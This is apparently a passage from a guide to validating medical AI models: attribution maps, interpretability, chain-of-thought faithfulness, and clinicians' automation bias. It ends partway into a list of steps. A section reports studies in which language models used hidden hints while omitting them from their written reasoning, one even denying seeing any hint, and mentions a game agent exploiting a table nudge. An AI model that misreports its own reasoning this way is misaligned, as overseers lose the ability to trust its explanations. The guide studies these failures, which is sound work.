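| Output | When a check is possible | What the check can establish |
|---|---|---|
| A formal proof | Before anyone relies on it | Whether the theorem as stated is true, given the axioms |
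| A tumour's biomarker | Days later, if a laboratory tests the tissue | Whether this patient's tumour has the marker, apart from laboratory errors |
| A diagnosis from a scan | After a biopsy, an operation or months of follow-up, and sometimes never | Whether this patient had the disease |
| A 20% risk of dying within a year | A year later, and only across many patients | Whether about 20% of patients with that score died |
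| The benefit of admitting a patient | Never for one person, because nobody sees the alternative | The average benefit in a trial |

A single patient's outcome cannot show whether a predicted 20% risk of death was right. Treatment also changes the outcome, so the later record may not test the original prediction. For predictions like this, the user has to judge the model by its results on other patients, which can mislead if the model relied on shortcuts. If it answered questions about textbook images by relying on their wording, its good record is little evidence that it can read a blurred scan from a new machine.

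Users can sometimes check part of a decision without knowing how the model reached its answer. A nurse can compare a blood test result that a model copied from a scanned form with the form itself, and a laboratory can confirm a suspected mutation before treatment starts. If no such check exists, as when a model advises sending a pneumonia patient home, the hospital should first run the model on the hospital's own recent cases with the right image, no image and another patient's image. If the advice stays much the same in all three, the hospital should not use the model for that decision.

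## Judging what explanations of a model's output can show

Giving a model the wrong image can show whether its advice depends on the image, but not which part of the image it used or how. Many developers therefore offer an explanation with the output, such as a picture marking the parts of the input that mattered, the model's written reasoning, or an analysis of activity inside the network. All of these can help uncover a shortcut, but they show less than users tend to assume, so a plausible explanation can make a faulty model look sound.

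### How attribution maps work

An *attribution map* gives each part of an input a score for its influence on the output, and usually shows the scores as colours laid over the image. The simplest method uses the gradient. If *S* is the model's score for pneumonia and *x* is the brightness of a pixel, the map shows

∂*S*/∂*x*

for every pixel, which is how fast the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Other methods divide the score itself among the pixels. In layer-wise relevance propagation, software works backwards from the output, splitting the score at each layer of the network until every pixel has a share *R*. The shares add up to the output:

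*R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*ₙ = *f*(*x*)

The two approaches can disagree even about a trivial model. Suppose a risk score adds 2 points for each previous heart attack and 0.1 points for each year of age. A 50-year-old who has had one heart attack scores 7. A heart attack matters 20 times as much as a year of age by the gradient, but age matters more by shares, because it accounts for 5 of the 7 points. Both results are correct, but a user who sees only a coloured picture can't tell which measure it shows.

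### The horse classifier

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known success of attribution maps. It compares a deep neural network with a classifier that used an older technique, Fisher vectors, on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses accurately. The neural network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, but many of the Fisher vector model's maps highlighted the bottom left corner, where a copyright tag named the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, which nobody had noticed before.

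The researchers then used the maps to decide what to edit in the pictures. When they cut out the tag, the Fisher vector model could no longer recognise the horse, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector model's answer changed from "car" to "horse". These edits, rather than the maps, prove that the Fisher vector model relied on the tag.

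The parts a map leaves out can also be revealing. One network played a pinball video game better than people do, but late in training its maps no longer highlighted the flippers. Lapuschkin and colleagues watched the games and saw that the network kept scoring by nudging the table, which would have ended the game on a real machine.

Examining maps one at a time is slow, and people miss things. The researchers therefore wrote software, SpRAy, that sorts a model's maps into groups of similar ones. It found four groups for horses: horse and rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, the tag in upright photographs, and the tag in wide ones. It also showed that the neural network, which had looked sound on horses, recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding added to make photographs square. For aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue. People had already looked through maps for all 20 kinds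 of object without spotting this. However, Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy works poorly when the clue is complex or when very few examples break the spurious pattern.

### Maps that survive when the model is scrambled

If a saliency map explains what a model has learned, it should change when that learning is removed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing a network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output. They also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks could memorise the labels but did no better than chance on new images.

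When the researchers randomised the network's weights, plain gradient maps changed a great deal, and so did those from GradCAM, a method that marks broad regions using a late layer of the network. But Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, which produce sharper maps, gave almost the same map as before. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model. A doctor who sees a crisp outline of the lungs may conclude that the model examined them, although these methods would draw almost the same outline for a network with random weights.

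Other methods failed less obviously. *Integrated gradients* adds up the gradients as the image changes from a blank baseline to its full form, then multiplies the result by the difference between the image and the baseline. In a test on a photograph of a bird, the bird remained visible in the map after the researchers scrambled several of the model's layers, so someone judging by eye would have noticed little wrong. Yet the signs of the scores, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, no longer had any relation to the original ones. The bird stayed visible because the multiplication copies the image's shape into the map, whatever the gradients are.

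The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls this check a necessary condition for any explanation method. Passing it shows that the map depends on the model, but not that the map marks the right evidence. A buyer can ask the developer to repeat the maps using a copy of the model with random weights, which requires no further training.

### Clues that the user does not suspect

The researchers who studied the horse classifier could recognise the copyright tag as irrelevant once they saw it highlighted. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations also help people who do not know what to look for. They trained models to estimate a child's bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis in knee X-rays or identify dog breeds. To give the models known faults, they added a hospital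 tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class only. They counted a model as faulty if adding the same feature to other images switched more than 85% of its answers to that class, and as sound if it switched less than 10%.

They then compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the tag, using a measure of visual similarity on which 1 means identical. Here are the results for images that contained the tag:

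| Method | Hand X-rays, faulty model | Hand X-rays, sound model | Dogs, faulty model | Dogs, sound model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad (average over noisy copies) | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided BackProp | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps marked the tag when the model relied on it, but also when the model did not, and for dogs there was hardly any difference. The tag's sharp edges and high contrast may be enough to make it stand out. A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to cut it out of the image and run the model again, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did, but it does not prove that the model is using a shortcut. For the blurred background, none of the methods reliably revealed the fault, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

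A user who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at images without one. On hand X-rays without the tag, the maps from faulty and sound models had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert anyone to the problem. By their own scale, though, these scores indicate only a weak resemblance, so the fault did change the maps somewhat. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown clues after all, and proposes a way to measure how well they do it. Comparing explanations is difficult in practice because a hospital has one model and no sound version of it.

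The same study tested a method that measures how strongly an output depends on a concept the user defines with examples, such as "striped". This method gave fewer false alarms than the maps, but it could find a clue only if somebody thought to define it. The researchers also asked 200 people whether they would recommend the dog models. Whichever kind of explanation they saw, people did not firmly reject the faulty models unless they had been told about the clue.

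### A map of the lung does not identify the sign

If a pneumonia model passes the scrambling test and its maps centre on the lungs, it may have detected the cloudy patches that pneumonia causes. Or it may have detected a chest drain, a scanner's contrast setting or traces of a hospital's image compression, all of which are present in the same pixels. Zech and colleagues and Bender and colleagues found that a small part of an image can be enough to identify the hospital or device it came from, so a model that used either clue could have a map that looks medically perfect.

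In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, shows two saliency maps for a photograph of a husky. One explains the answer "Siberian husky" and the other explains "transverse flute", but they look almost the same. Both mark the dog's face, so they give no reason to prefer one answer over the other.

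Location is more informative when theory predicts where the evidence should be. X-rays that hit a crystal reflect strongly only at angles θ that satisfy Bragg's law,

*n*λ = 2*d* sin θ

where λ is the wavelength, *d* is the distance between layers of atoms and *n* is a whole number. Each crystal structure therefore produces peaks at known positions. Redad Mehdi and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University used such patterns to train two networks to estimate the proportions of two crystal structures in a titanium alloy, in a study published in *Communications Materials* in October 2026. According to Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates*, one network had first learned from everyday photographs, and the other had also learned from simulated diffraction patterns. Both then trained on the same 250 real patterns and reached similar accuracy.

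Attention maps and robustness tests showed that the second network relied on the peaks, while the first relied on background texture and pixel noise. The maps are better evidence here than in a chest X-ray, because a network that relies on the spaces between the peaks is using the wrong part of the pattern, whatever it detects there. The robustness tests pointed to the same conclusion without depending on the maps. The comparison also suggests a remedy for materials scientists, since a network can learn the relevant physics from simulated data when real measurements are scarce.

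### Maps for clues that people cannot see

Networks can often tell a patient's sex from a chest X-ray or brain scan by signs that doctors can't identify, so nobody would recognise those signs on a map. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) developed OSCAR, a method for this case. It compares the model under test with two others. One predicts the patient's sex. The other is a baseline that makes the same diagnosis as the model under test but was trained on data in which sex and disease are unrelated, or nearly so.

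The software makes attribution maps from all three models for the same images, divides the images into regions and ranks the regions by importance. It then takes each region's median rank across all the images. If the tested model ranks the regions much as the sex predictor does, it may be using signs of sex. But two models may also agree simply because both rely on the lungs. OSCAR therefore removes the agreement that the baseline can account for, by calculating a partial correlation:

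*r*(T,S given B) = [*r*(T,S) − *r*(T,B) × *r*(S,B)] / √[(1 − *r*(T,B)²)(1 − *r*(S,B)²)]

Suppose the tested model's output has a correlation of 0.5 with the baseline's, and the sex predictor's output has a correlation of 0.4 with the baseline's. If the tested model and the sex predictor have a correlation of 0.2 with each other, their partial correlation controlling for the baseline is zero, because the baseline accounts for all of the correlation between them. If their correlation is 0.8, the partial correlation is 0.76, and the tested model needs a closer look.

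To check the method, Achara and colleagues trained models on 10,000 X-rays to detect fluid around the lungs. Fluid appeared in 99.5% of the women's images and 0.5% of the men's. The partial correlation was about 0.9 for one type of network and 0.8 for another, and it fell towards zero as the researchers added images that broke this pattern. But a simple classifier could still read the patient's sex from the first network's internal features almost as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.91 compared with 0.92. The partial correlation therefore tracked the model's reliance on sex much more closely than the classifier's score did.

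OSCAR can find clues that people cannot see, but only if the auditor already suspects them, because the auditor must name the attribute and have it recorded for every image. Its results also depend on the quality of the underlying maps, and a correlation between rankings does not prove that the network relies on the attribute. As a further check, the researchers reduced the influence of the regions that OSCAR had marked. In photographs of faces, where gender was the clue to hair colour, this raised one network's accuracy in its worst group from 21% to 75%. In chest X-rays, worst-group accuracy rose from 26% to 30% for one network and fell from 35% to 33% for the other. The method probably located the clue in the faces, but there is little evidence that it did so in the X-rays, where signs of sex may be spread across the whole image.

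### Reasoning that a model writes out

Language models can write a series of steps before they answer, which researchers call a *chain of thought*. The model generates the steps one word at a time, and each word can influence those that follow. Writing the steps often improves the answer, so they can be part of how the model reaches it. A reader can see what text came before the answer, but that text may leave out something that influenced the answer, just as a model can write a fluent report on an X-ray that nobody supplied.

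Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by adding cues to prompts that could sway the models' answers. In one experiment, they arranged the example questions in the prompt so that the right answer was always "A". GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then tended to choose "A" for new questions. The models gave plausible reasons for their wrong answers and did not mention the pattern. Accuracy fell most, by 36 percentage points, in a different experiment, where the prompt suggested a wrong answer to GPT-3.5.

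In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic tested whether models trained to reason at length mention what influenced their answers. They asked questions with and without a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and looked at the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The explanations that left out the hint were longer on average, so brevity does not account for the omission.

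These percentages cover only the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. If a hint changes 200 answers out of 1,000 and the model mentions it in 50 of those 200, the rate is 25%, but this does not mean that three quarters of all the model's explanations are misleading. The rates are also for models from early 2025. A hospital can measure the rate for its own model by putting a stray mark beside one of the listed diagnoses in a few hundred cases. It should also run each case several times without the mark, because answers sometimes change by chance.

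Asking the model directly is not a reliable alternative. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier research in which reasoning models used a hint but wrote "I don't see any hints in this question".

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that these experiments set the wrong standard, because a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The argument has some merit, since every explanation leaves things out and the steps a model does write may still have shaped its answer. But someone checking for shortcuts needs to know about the omitted hint. If a chain of thought mentions an improper clue, that is a useful warning, but the lack of any mention gives little assurance that the model didn't use one.

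The written steps can also be wrong when the answer is right. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* reports that models sometimes reason correctly and then give a wrong answer, or the reverse, and that models trained on nonsensical steps can still answer correctly. A doctor who finds no error in the steps has therefore checked an argument for the diagnosis, which may not be how the model reached it. This check is still useful because a sound argument from true facts supports the diagnosis wherever the argument came from, but it requires the doctor to verify the facts in the patient's record or on the scan as well as the logic.

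### Looking inside the network

Researchers who have a network's weights can record the activity of its parts while it processes an input, and look for a part whose activity follows something recognisable, such as printed text. This shows what information is present. To learn whether the output depends on that information, they have to alter the part or switch it off and see whether the output changes.

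*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026) examines how vision transformers process chest X-rays. A vision transformer divides an image into small squares, here 196 of them, and has parts called *attention heads* that control how much information it takes from each. The researchers examined all 144 heads in one network and found one that placed 35% of its attention on a single square of printed text in the first X-ray they examined. An equal share would have been 0.5%. In 123 of 200 X-rays from a COVID-19 collection, this head attended at least twice as strongly to the top left corner as to the centre.

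To see whether the text was responsible, they filled in the corner with realistic texture. The head's attention to the lungs rose by an average of 52% in the 123 affected images and stayed the same in the others. They then switched off the head in a network trained to diagnose chest conditions. The diagnosis changed in 4.9% of the affected images and 5.2% of the others. Switching off three suspect heads together changed the diagnosis in 9.8% and 11.7%, respectively. Switching off the heads that seemed to respond to the text therefore affected the images with text no more than the others.

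Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that removing a few parts of the network makes no difference because many parts carry the information, and that inspection can find a problem that tests of the output cannot. The results fit equally well with the less alarming explanation that the text hardly affects the diagnosis. The experiment with the filled-in corner showed that text draws the head's attention, but it didn't measure any effect on the diagnosis. They found the head in a network trained on everyday photographs, so the head cannot have developed there as a way to predict disease from hospital labels. It may respond to any small area of high contrast.

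They also report that further training on X-rays may entrench the behaviour, but the share of affected images rose only from 61.5% to 62.5%, an increase of two images in 200.

A simple test of the output could settle whether the model relies on the text. If the diagnosis changes when someone edits the text out of the input, the model relies on it. The test works however many parts of the model carry the information, because the edit removes the clue from all of them at once. Inspection is still useful for suggesting which edit to try.

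There is better evidence that internal features can predict failures when researchers already know how a model solves a task. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) covers five language tasks. In one, a model had to decide whether an item's price lay between two limits, which requires comparing the price with each limit. The researchers located the internal activity that carried these comparisons, then copied it from a new question into the model's processing of older questions that it had answered correctly. If the older answers changed to match the new one, the model was probably still using the same method, so its new answer was more likely to be right.

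This predicted correctness better than the model's confidence or other internal signals when Huang and colleagues altered the questions, for example by replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign. It improved the average AUROC for predicting correct answers by about 14% over earlier methods. But they began with a description of the right method that other researchers had already worked out, and nobody has a comparable description for recognising every form of pneumonia in an X-ray.

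### Models that people can read

To avoid these difficulties, Rudin proposes using models simple enough to read for high-stakes decisions, instead of explaining complex ones. An explanation that matched a complex model in every case would be as complicated as the model itself, so a simpler one must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model for 90% of patients, the user does not know which patients are in the other 10%. Rudin also denies that readable models are generally less accurate. A list of three rules, using only age, sex and previous offences, predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS.

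Some of the medical evidence supports this. The simpler forecasts of hip fractures in Sweden, for example, were about as accurate as the most complex one. The Pittsburgh pneumonia project is a harder case, because the team gave up a clear gain in accuracy when it rejected the neural network. If such a gain holds for a hospital's own patients, refusing the complex model may also lead to deaths, and the hospital has to weigh that risk against the danger of errors it can't see.

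People can also read a model and still miss what is wrong with it. The Pittsburgh team caught the asthma rule but missed two similar patterns. A readable model that predicts the cost of care will be just as misleading about illness as an unreadable one. But anyone who suspects a fault in a readable model can look up the weight in question and change it.

The argument for readable models is weakest for images and free text, because a single pixel has no meaning and a list of thousands of pixel weights is no easier to understand than a neural network. Some developers try to build networks whose output they can trace to separate parts of an image. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes one, and its maps of those parts change greatly when the researchers randomise its weights, as they should. But a hospital that used such a network on chest X-rays would learn only which part of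 the lung counted towards the diagnosis, not whether the network had detected disease or a scanner's mark there.

For tables of patient data, a hospital should start with a readable model and accept a complex one only if it does clearly better on the hospital's own patients. For scans, it will usually have to accept a complex model. It can use maps and internal analysis to choose which clues to remove or alter, but should base its decision on how those changes affect the diagnoses.

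## Testing whether human reviewers catch the error

Some errors will remain however carefully a hospital tests its model, and many institutions rely on a person to catch them. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, points out that this assumes people will review AI output effectively and consistently, which they don't always do. In Obermeyer and colleagues' study, for example, doctors could overrule the cost-based ranking but undid little of its bias.

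A test of human reviewers has to count both the errors they correct and the right answers they make wrong. Suppose a model is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. If a reviewer corrects 40 of the 100 errors but also changes 45 right answers to wrong ones, the number of right answers falls to 895.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without weighing contrary evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. They saw suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

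| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. These figures don't show how they would have done without suggestions, so some of the gap between their results with correct and wrong suggestions may reflect help from the correct ones. Reviewers can likewise come to trust a model that uses a shortcut, because it is right until it is used on patients for whom the shortcut fails.

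### False labels that experience seemed to confirm

Reviewers who see what happens to their patients can discover that a model is wrong. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians would. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 of them highly sensitive to a new drug and the other 30 less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether that patient had recovered.

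The labels were false, because the drug worked equally well in both groups. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, the drug did nothing, and 70% recovered either way. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates in percentage points:

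effectiveness = P(recovery | drug) − P(recovery | no drug)

This gives 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

| Experiment | Label | Patients treated | Average rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (105 physicians) | Highly sensitive | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| 1 | Less sensitive | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| 2 (118 physicians) | Highly sensitive | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| 2 | Less sensitive | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

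In the first experiment, the average physician left about 13 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated. Treating them would have led to about seven more recoveries. In the second experiment, the physicians believed that the false labels were right and that a useless drug worked.

The second mistake is a *causal illusion*, a belief that one thing causes another when the two are unrelated. The average treatment rates in the second experiment show what a typical physician would have seen:

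| Label | Treated | Recovered after treatment | Not treated | Recovered without treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly sensitive | 23 | 16 | 7 | 5 |
| Less sensitive | 11 | 8 | 19 | 13 |

Someone who remembers the successes will recall 16 treated patients who recovered in the first group and only eight in the second, so the drug seems to work better in the first. But the difference arose because the physician treated twice as many patients in that group. The recovery rate was about 70% in both groups, with or without treatment, and a reviewer has to compare treated patients with untreated ones to see this. A physician who believes the "highly sensitive" label will leave few of those patients untreated, and so will have little to compare with. Police records can mislead in a similar way when officers patrol some areas more than others.

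The evidence was even more misleading when the drug worked. About 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would have recovered, compared with 14 of the others, simply because more of the first group got the drug.

Physicians who gave the useless drug more often also tended to rate it more highly. The correlation was 0.57 for patients labelled less sensitive and 0.23 for the rest. These correlations fit the explanation, but Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that they don't prove it. Physicians who already thought the drug was working may have given it more often.

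The study's design limits how directly these figures apply to a hospital. The researchers recruited the physicians online and relied on their word that they were doctors. The physicians had no medical history to consult, had no prior knowledge of the disease, and could only give the drug or withhold it. Nobody told them whether the AI was validated or experimental, so they may reasonably have assumed it was sound. That assumption made it sensible to defer to the AI at the start, but it is a weaker defence of their final ratings, which they gave after seeing 60 outcomes.

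The experiments also don't show that labels from an AI mislead people more than other labels do, because they had no comparison group. The researchers' earlier study, *The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources*, found the same pattern among members of the public without presenting the labels as coming from an AI.

Vinas said in an interview for Digital Health Insights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) that training in critical thinking can reduce causal illusions. A hospital can also show its staff the recovery rates with and without treatment for each label, so they don't have to work them out from memory. But if nearly everyone with one label gets the treatment, that comparison requires a trial.

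### Giving reviewers an explanation

An explanation can fail to reveal a shortcut, and one that does reveal it helps only if the reviewer notices the problem and acts on it. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in 2022 and 2023 with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their X-rays, and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

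The clinicians assessed two patients without help, then six with a model's predictions. The model was deliberately biased for three of those six. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that predicted pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older. About half of the clinicians also saw attribution maps. For this model, the maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

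| Model | Change in accuracy without maps | Change in accuracy with maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to the clinicians' unaided accuracy of 73%. With the biased model, the maps improved accuracy by only about two points, which could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the study doesn't rule out a useful benefit, but even a 7.2-point gain would not have offset the accuracy lost by using the biased model.

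The Hospitalist reported that most of the lost accuracy came from clinicians diagnosing conditions that patients did not have. Jabbour told the magazine that the team had made the maps obviously wrong and was surprised that clinicians still relied on the predictions. The study was an online survey, and its participants were younger than average. Clinicians at work may be more careful with real patients, or they may be less careful because they are busy.

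Maps may also add little when a model is sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw its maps. The additional gain from the maps was not statistically significant.

Written explanations have a stronger effect, both good and bad. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 257 Chinese medical students 15 cases each. For each case, the students divided 100 percentage points among five drugs, saw advice from GPT-4o, and then divided the points again. Half of the students also saw the model's reasons. The advice was right about 73% of the time. "Accuracy" here means the average probability that students put on the correct drug.

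| Advice | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 points |
| Wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 points |

The model's explanations pushed students towards its advice whether or not the advice was right. They still raised average accuracy by about 3.3 points (0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9). If the 6.3-point gain with right advice and the 4.9-point loss with wrong advice stayed the same, explanations would raise average accuracy whenever the advice was right more than 44% of the time.

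When a model uses a shortcut, an average across all patients can hide poor results among those for whom the shortcut points to the wrong answer. The model may be right for 90% of patients overall but for only 30% of this group. Explanations would then improve decisions on average but make them worse for these patients.

Committing to a judgement before seeing the output gave the students limited protection, so hospitals may not avoid the problem by having reviewers do the same. Among students whose first answer was right, an average of only 35.7% stayed with the correct drug after receiving wrong advice without an explanation. This fell to 21.3% when the advice included an explanation.

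Half of the students saw advice as percentages, such as "70% medication B, 30% medication A", instead of a single recommendation. These students were more accurate after wrong advice, with or without explanations. When the advice was explained, they put 11.6% on the correct drug, compared with 7.3% for students who saw a single recommendation. Khanna and colleagues conclude that percentages made the harm from explanations worse, because explaining wrong advice lowered accuracy by 6.6 points with percentages and by 3.1 with a single recommendation. Students who saw percentages also did slightly worse when the advice was right, but a hospital that mainly wants reviewers to resist errors may still prefer percentages.

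The participants were 257 students answering exam questions, and experienced doctors may be harder to persuade. The researchers estimate that showing explanations selectively would be worth billions of dollars a year worldwide, but they extrapolated that figure from these students.

### Faulty advice from a chatbot

Trials with qualified physicians have found similar effects. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a chatbot's output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

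Physicians with the unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those exposed to errors. Their first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the group exposed to errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

Only half of the cases contained errors, so the averages understate the effect of each error. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the exposed physicians were right in only about 62% of the cases with errors. The training did not remove the problem. It may have helped somewhat, but every participant had it, so there was no untrained group for comparison.

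In 2026, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested a warning cue, reporting the results in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw two additions:

- a statement of ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to set their expectations
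- a numerical rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average judgement of three language models from different families

The physicians who saw the cue scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be slight or large. The trial tested both additions together, so it can't show which one helped.

The cue depends on the other models detecting the error. They have a good chance of detecting one that researchers inserted, because ChatGPT had not made it and another model may not either. A spurious pattern in widely available training data could lead all four models to the same wrong answer, and the traffic light would then reassure the physician. Before relying on such a cue, a hospital should check that it turns red for the errors its own model makes.

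### When people and AI do better together

People sometimes trust AI less than a familiar test. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, asked 372 Danish family doctors to estimate the chance that fictitious patients had a urinary tract infection. The doctors then saw a result from either a familiar dipstick test or an equally accurate hypothetical AI tool. They changed their estimates 41% less in response to the AI, and about a third of them practically ignored it.

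Doctors who used the AI often misread its results. The AI and the dipstick both detected 80% of infections and correctly cleared 60% of patients without one. A positive result from either test therefore doubles the odds of infection, while a negative result cuts them to a third. For a patient with a 50% chance of infection, a positive result should raise the chance to 67% and a negative one should lower it to 25%. The doctors allowed for the greater strength of a negative result with the dipstick but not with the AI. They gave the AI's negative results too little weight and prescribed more antibiotics after them than after a negative dipstick.

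The doctors also counted the same evidence twice. The AI's prediction already took the dipstick result into account, and the researchers told them so. Yet doctors who saw both results changed their estimates almost as if the two were independent. For the patient above, counting a positive result twice would raise the chance of infection to 80% instead of 67%.

Reviewers are most useful when they make different mistakes from the model. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* studied chest X-rays of patients who might have acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. The model was more consistent on easy images, and the physicians were better on difficult ones. Having the model read every image first and pass the ones it was uncertain about to a physician gave better results than either achieved alone. This works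 only if the model is uncertain when it is likely to be wrong. A model that relies on a shortcut can misread an image with high confidence, and the physician would then never see that image.

The benefit also depends on what the reviewer already knows. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a chatbot's suggestions helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and they helped much less when they were biased. The people who gain most from a model's advice may therefore be the least able to tell when it is wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that junior staff and non-specialists accept wrong outputs more often, and that people defer more when an output is harder to check.

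Simply giving doctors a chatbot may achieve little. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* summarises earlier trials, including one in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own. Benefits may be larger when physicians have training or a planned way of working with the chatbot.

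Results like these have led some people to question the need for a reviewer. Medical Economics describes an essay in *JAMA* arguing that where AI alone consistently outperforms people alone, it also outperforms the two together. That may be true for some tasks, but a hospital first has to know that the model is consistently better, including for patients in whom a suspected clue stops working.

A reviewer is most likely to help when the model is usually right, the reviewer has information or skills that the model lacks, and there is a practical way to check each output. A radiologist who can compare a new scan with last year's has the means to overrule a model that was given only the new one. An official who has only a risk score and two minutes to review it lacks the information and time to check whether the score is right.

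### Researchers as reviewers

Researchers who publish what a model has found are also reviewing its output. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett argue that AI tools can leave scientists believing they understand more than they do. They describe three such illusions:

- Scientists may think they can explain something because they can predict it. Someone who used the orbit model that Vafa and colleagues trained could make this mistake.
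- They may think they are considering every plausible hypothesis when they are considering only those that AI tools can test.
- They may think a tool is objective when its results reflect the views and choices of the people who supplied its data or built it.

Messeri and Crockett worry that these illusions will spread if many scientists adopt the same tools, because fewer colleagues will approach a question differently and notice what is missing. They argue from earlier research and don't measure how often AI misleads scientists. But the face-photograph study fits their description, because the researchers relied on a check that could not have exposed the likely error.

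A research team can test how well it resists such mistakes. One member adds a false clue to a copy of the data, such as a faint mark on most of the images from one group, and the others analyse the copy without knowing what the clue is. If they report the planted pattern as a discovery, their usual checks are too weak.

### A local test with planted errors

A hospital can test its reviewers in much the same way, by mixing known errors with correct outputs and counting how many of the errors they catch. Asking staff how much they trust the model does not replace this test. In the first experiment by Vinas and colleagues, neither the physicians' ratings of the AI's reliability nor their general attitudes to AI had a measurable effect on whom they treated. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that measures such as trust and acceptance often fail to show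 when AI is useful to clinicians.

The test can follow these steps:

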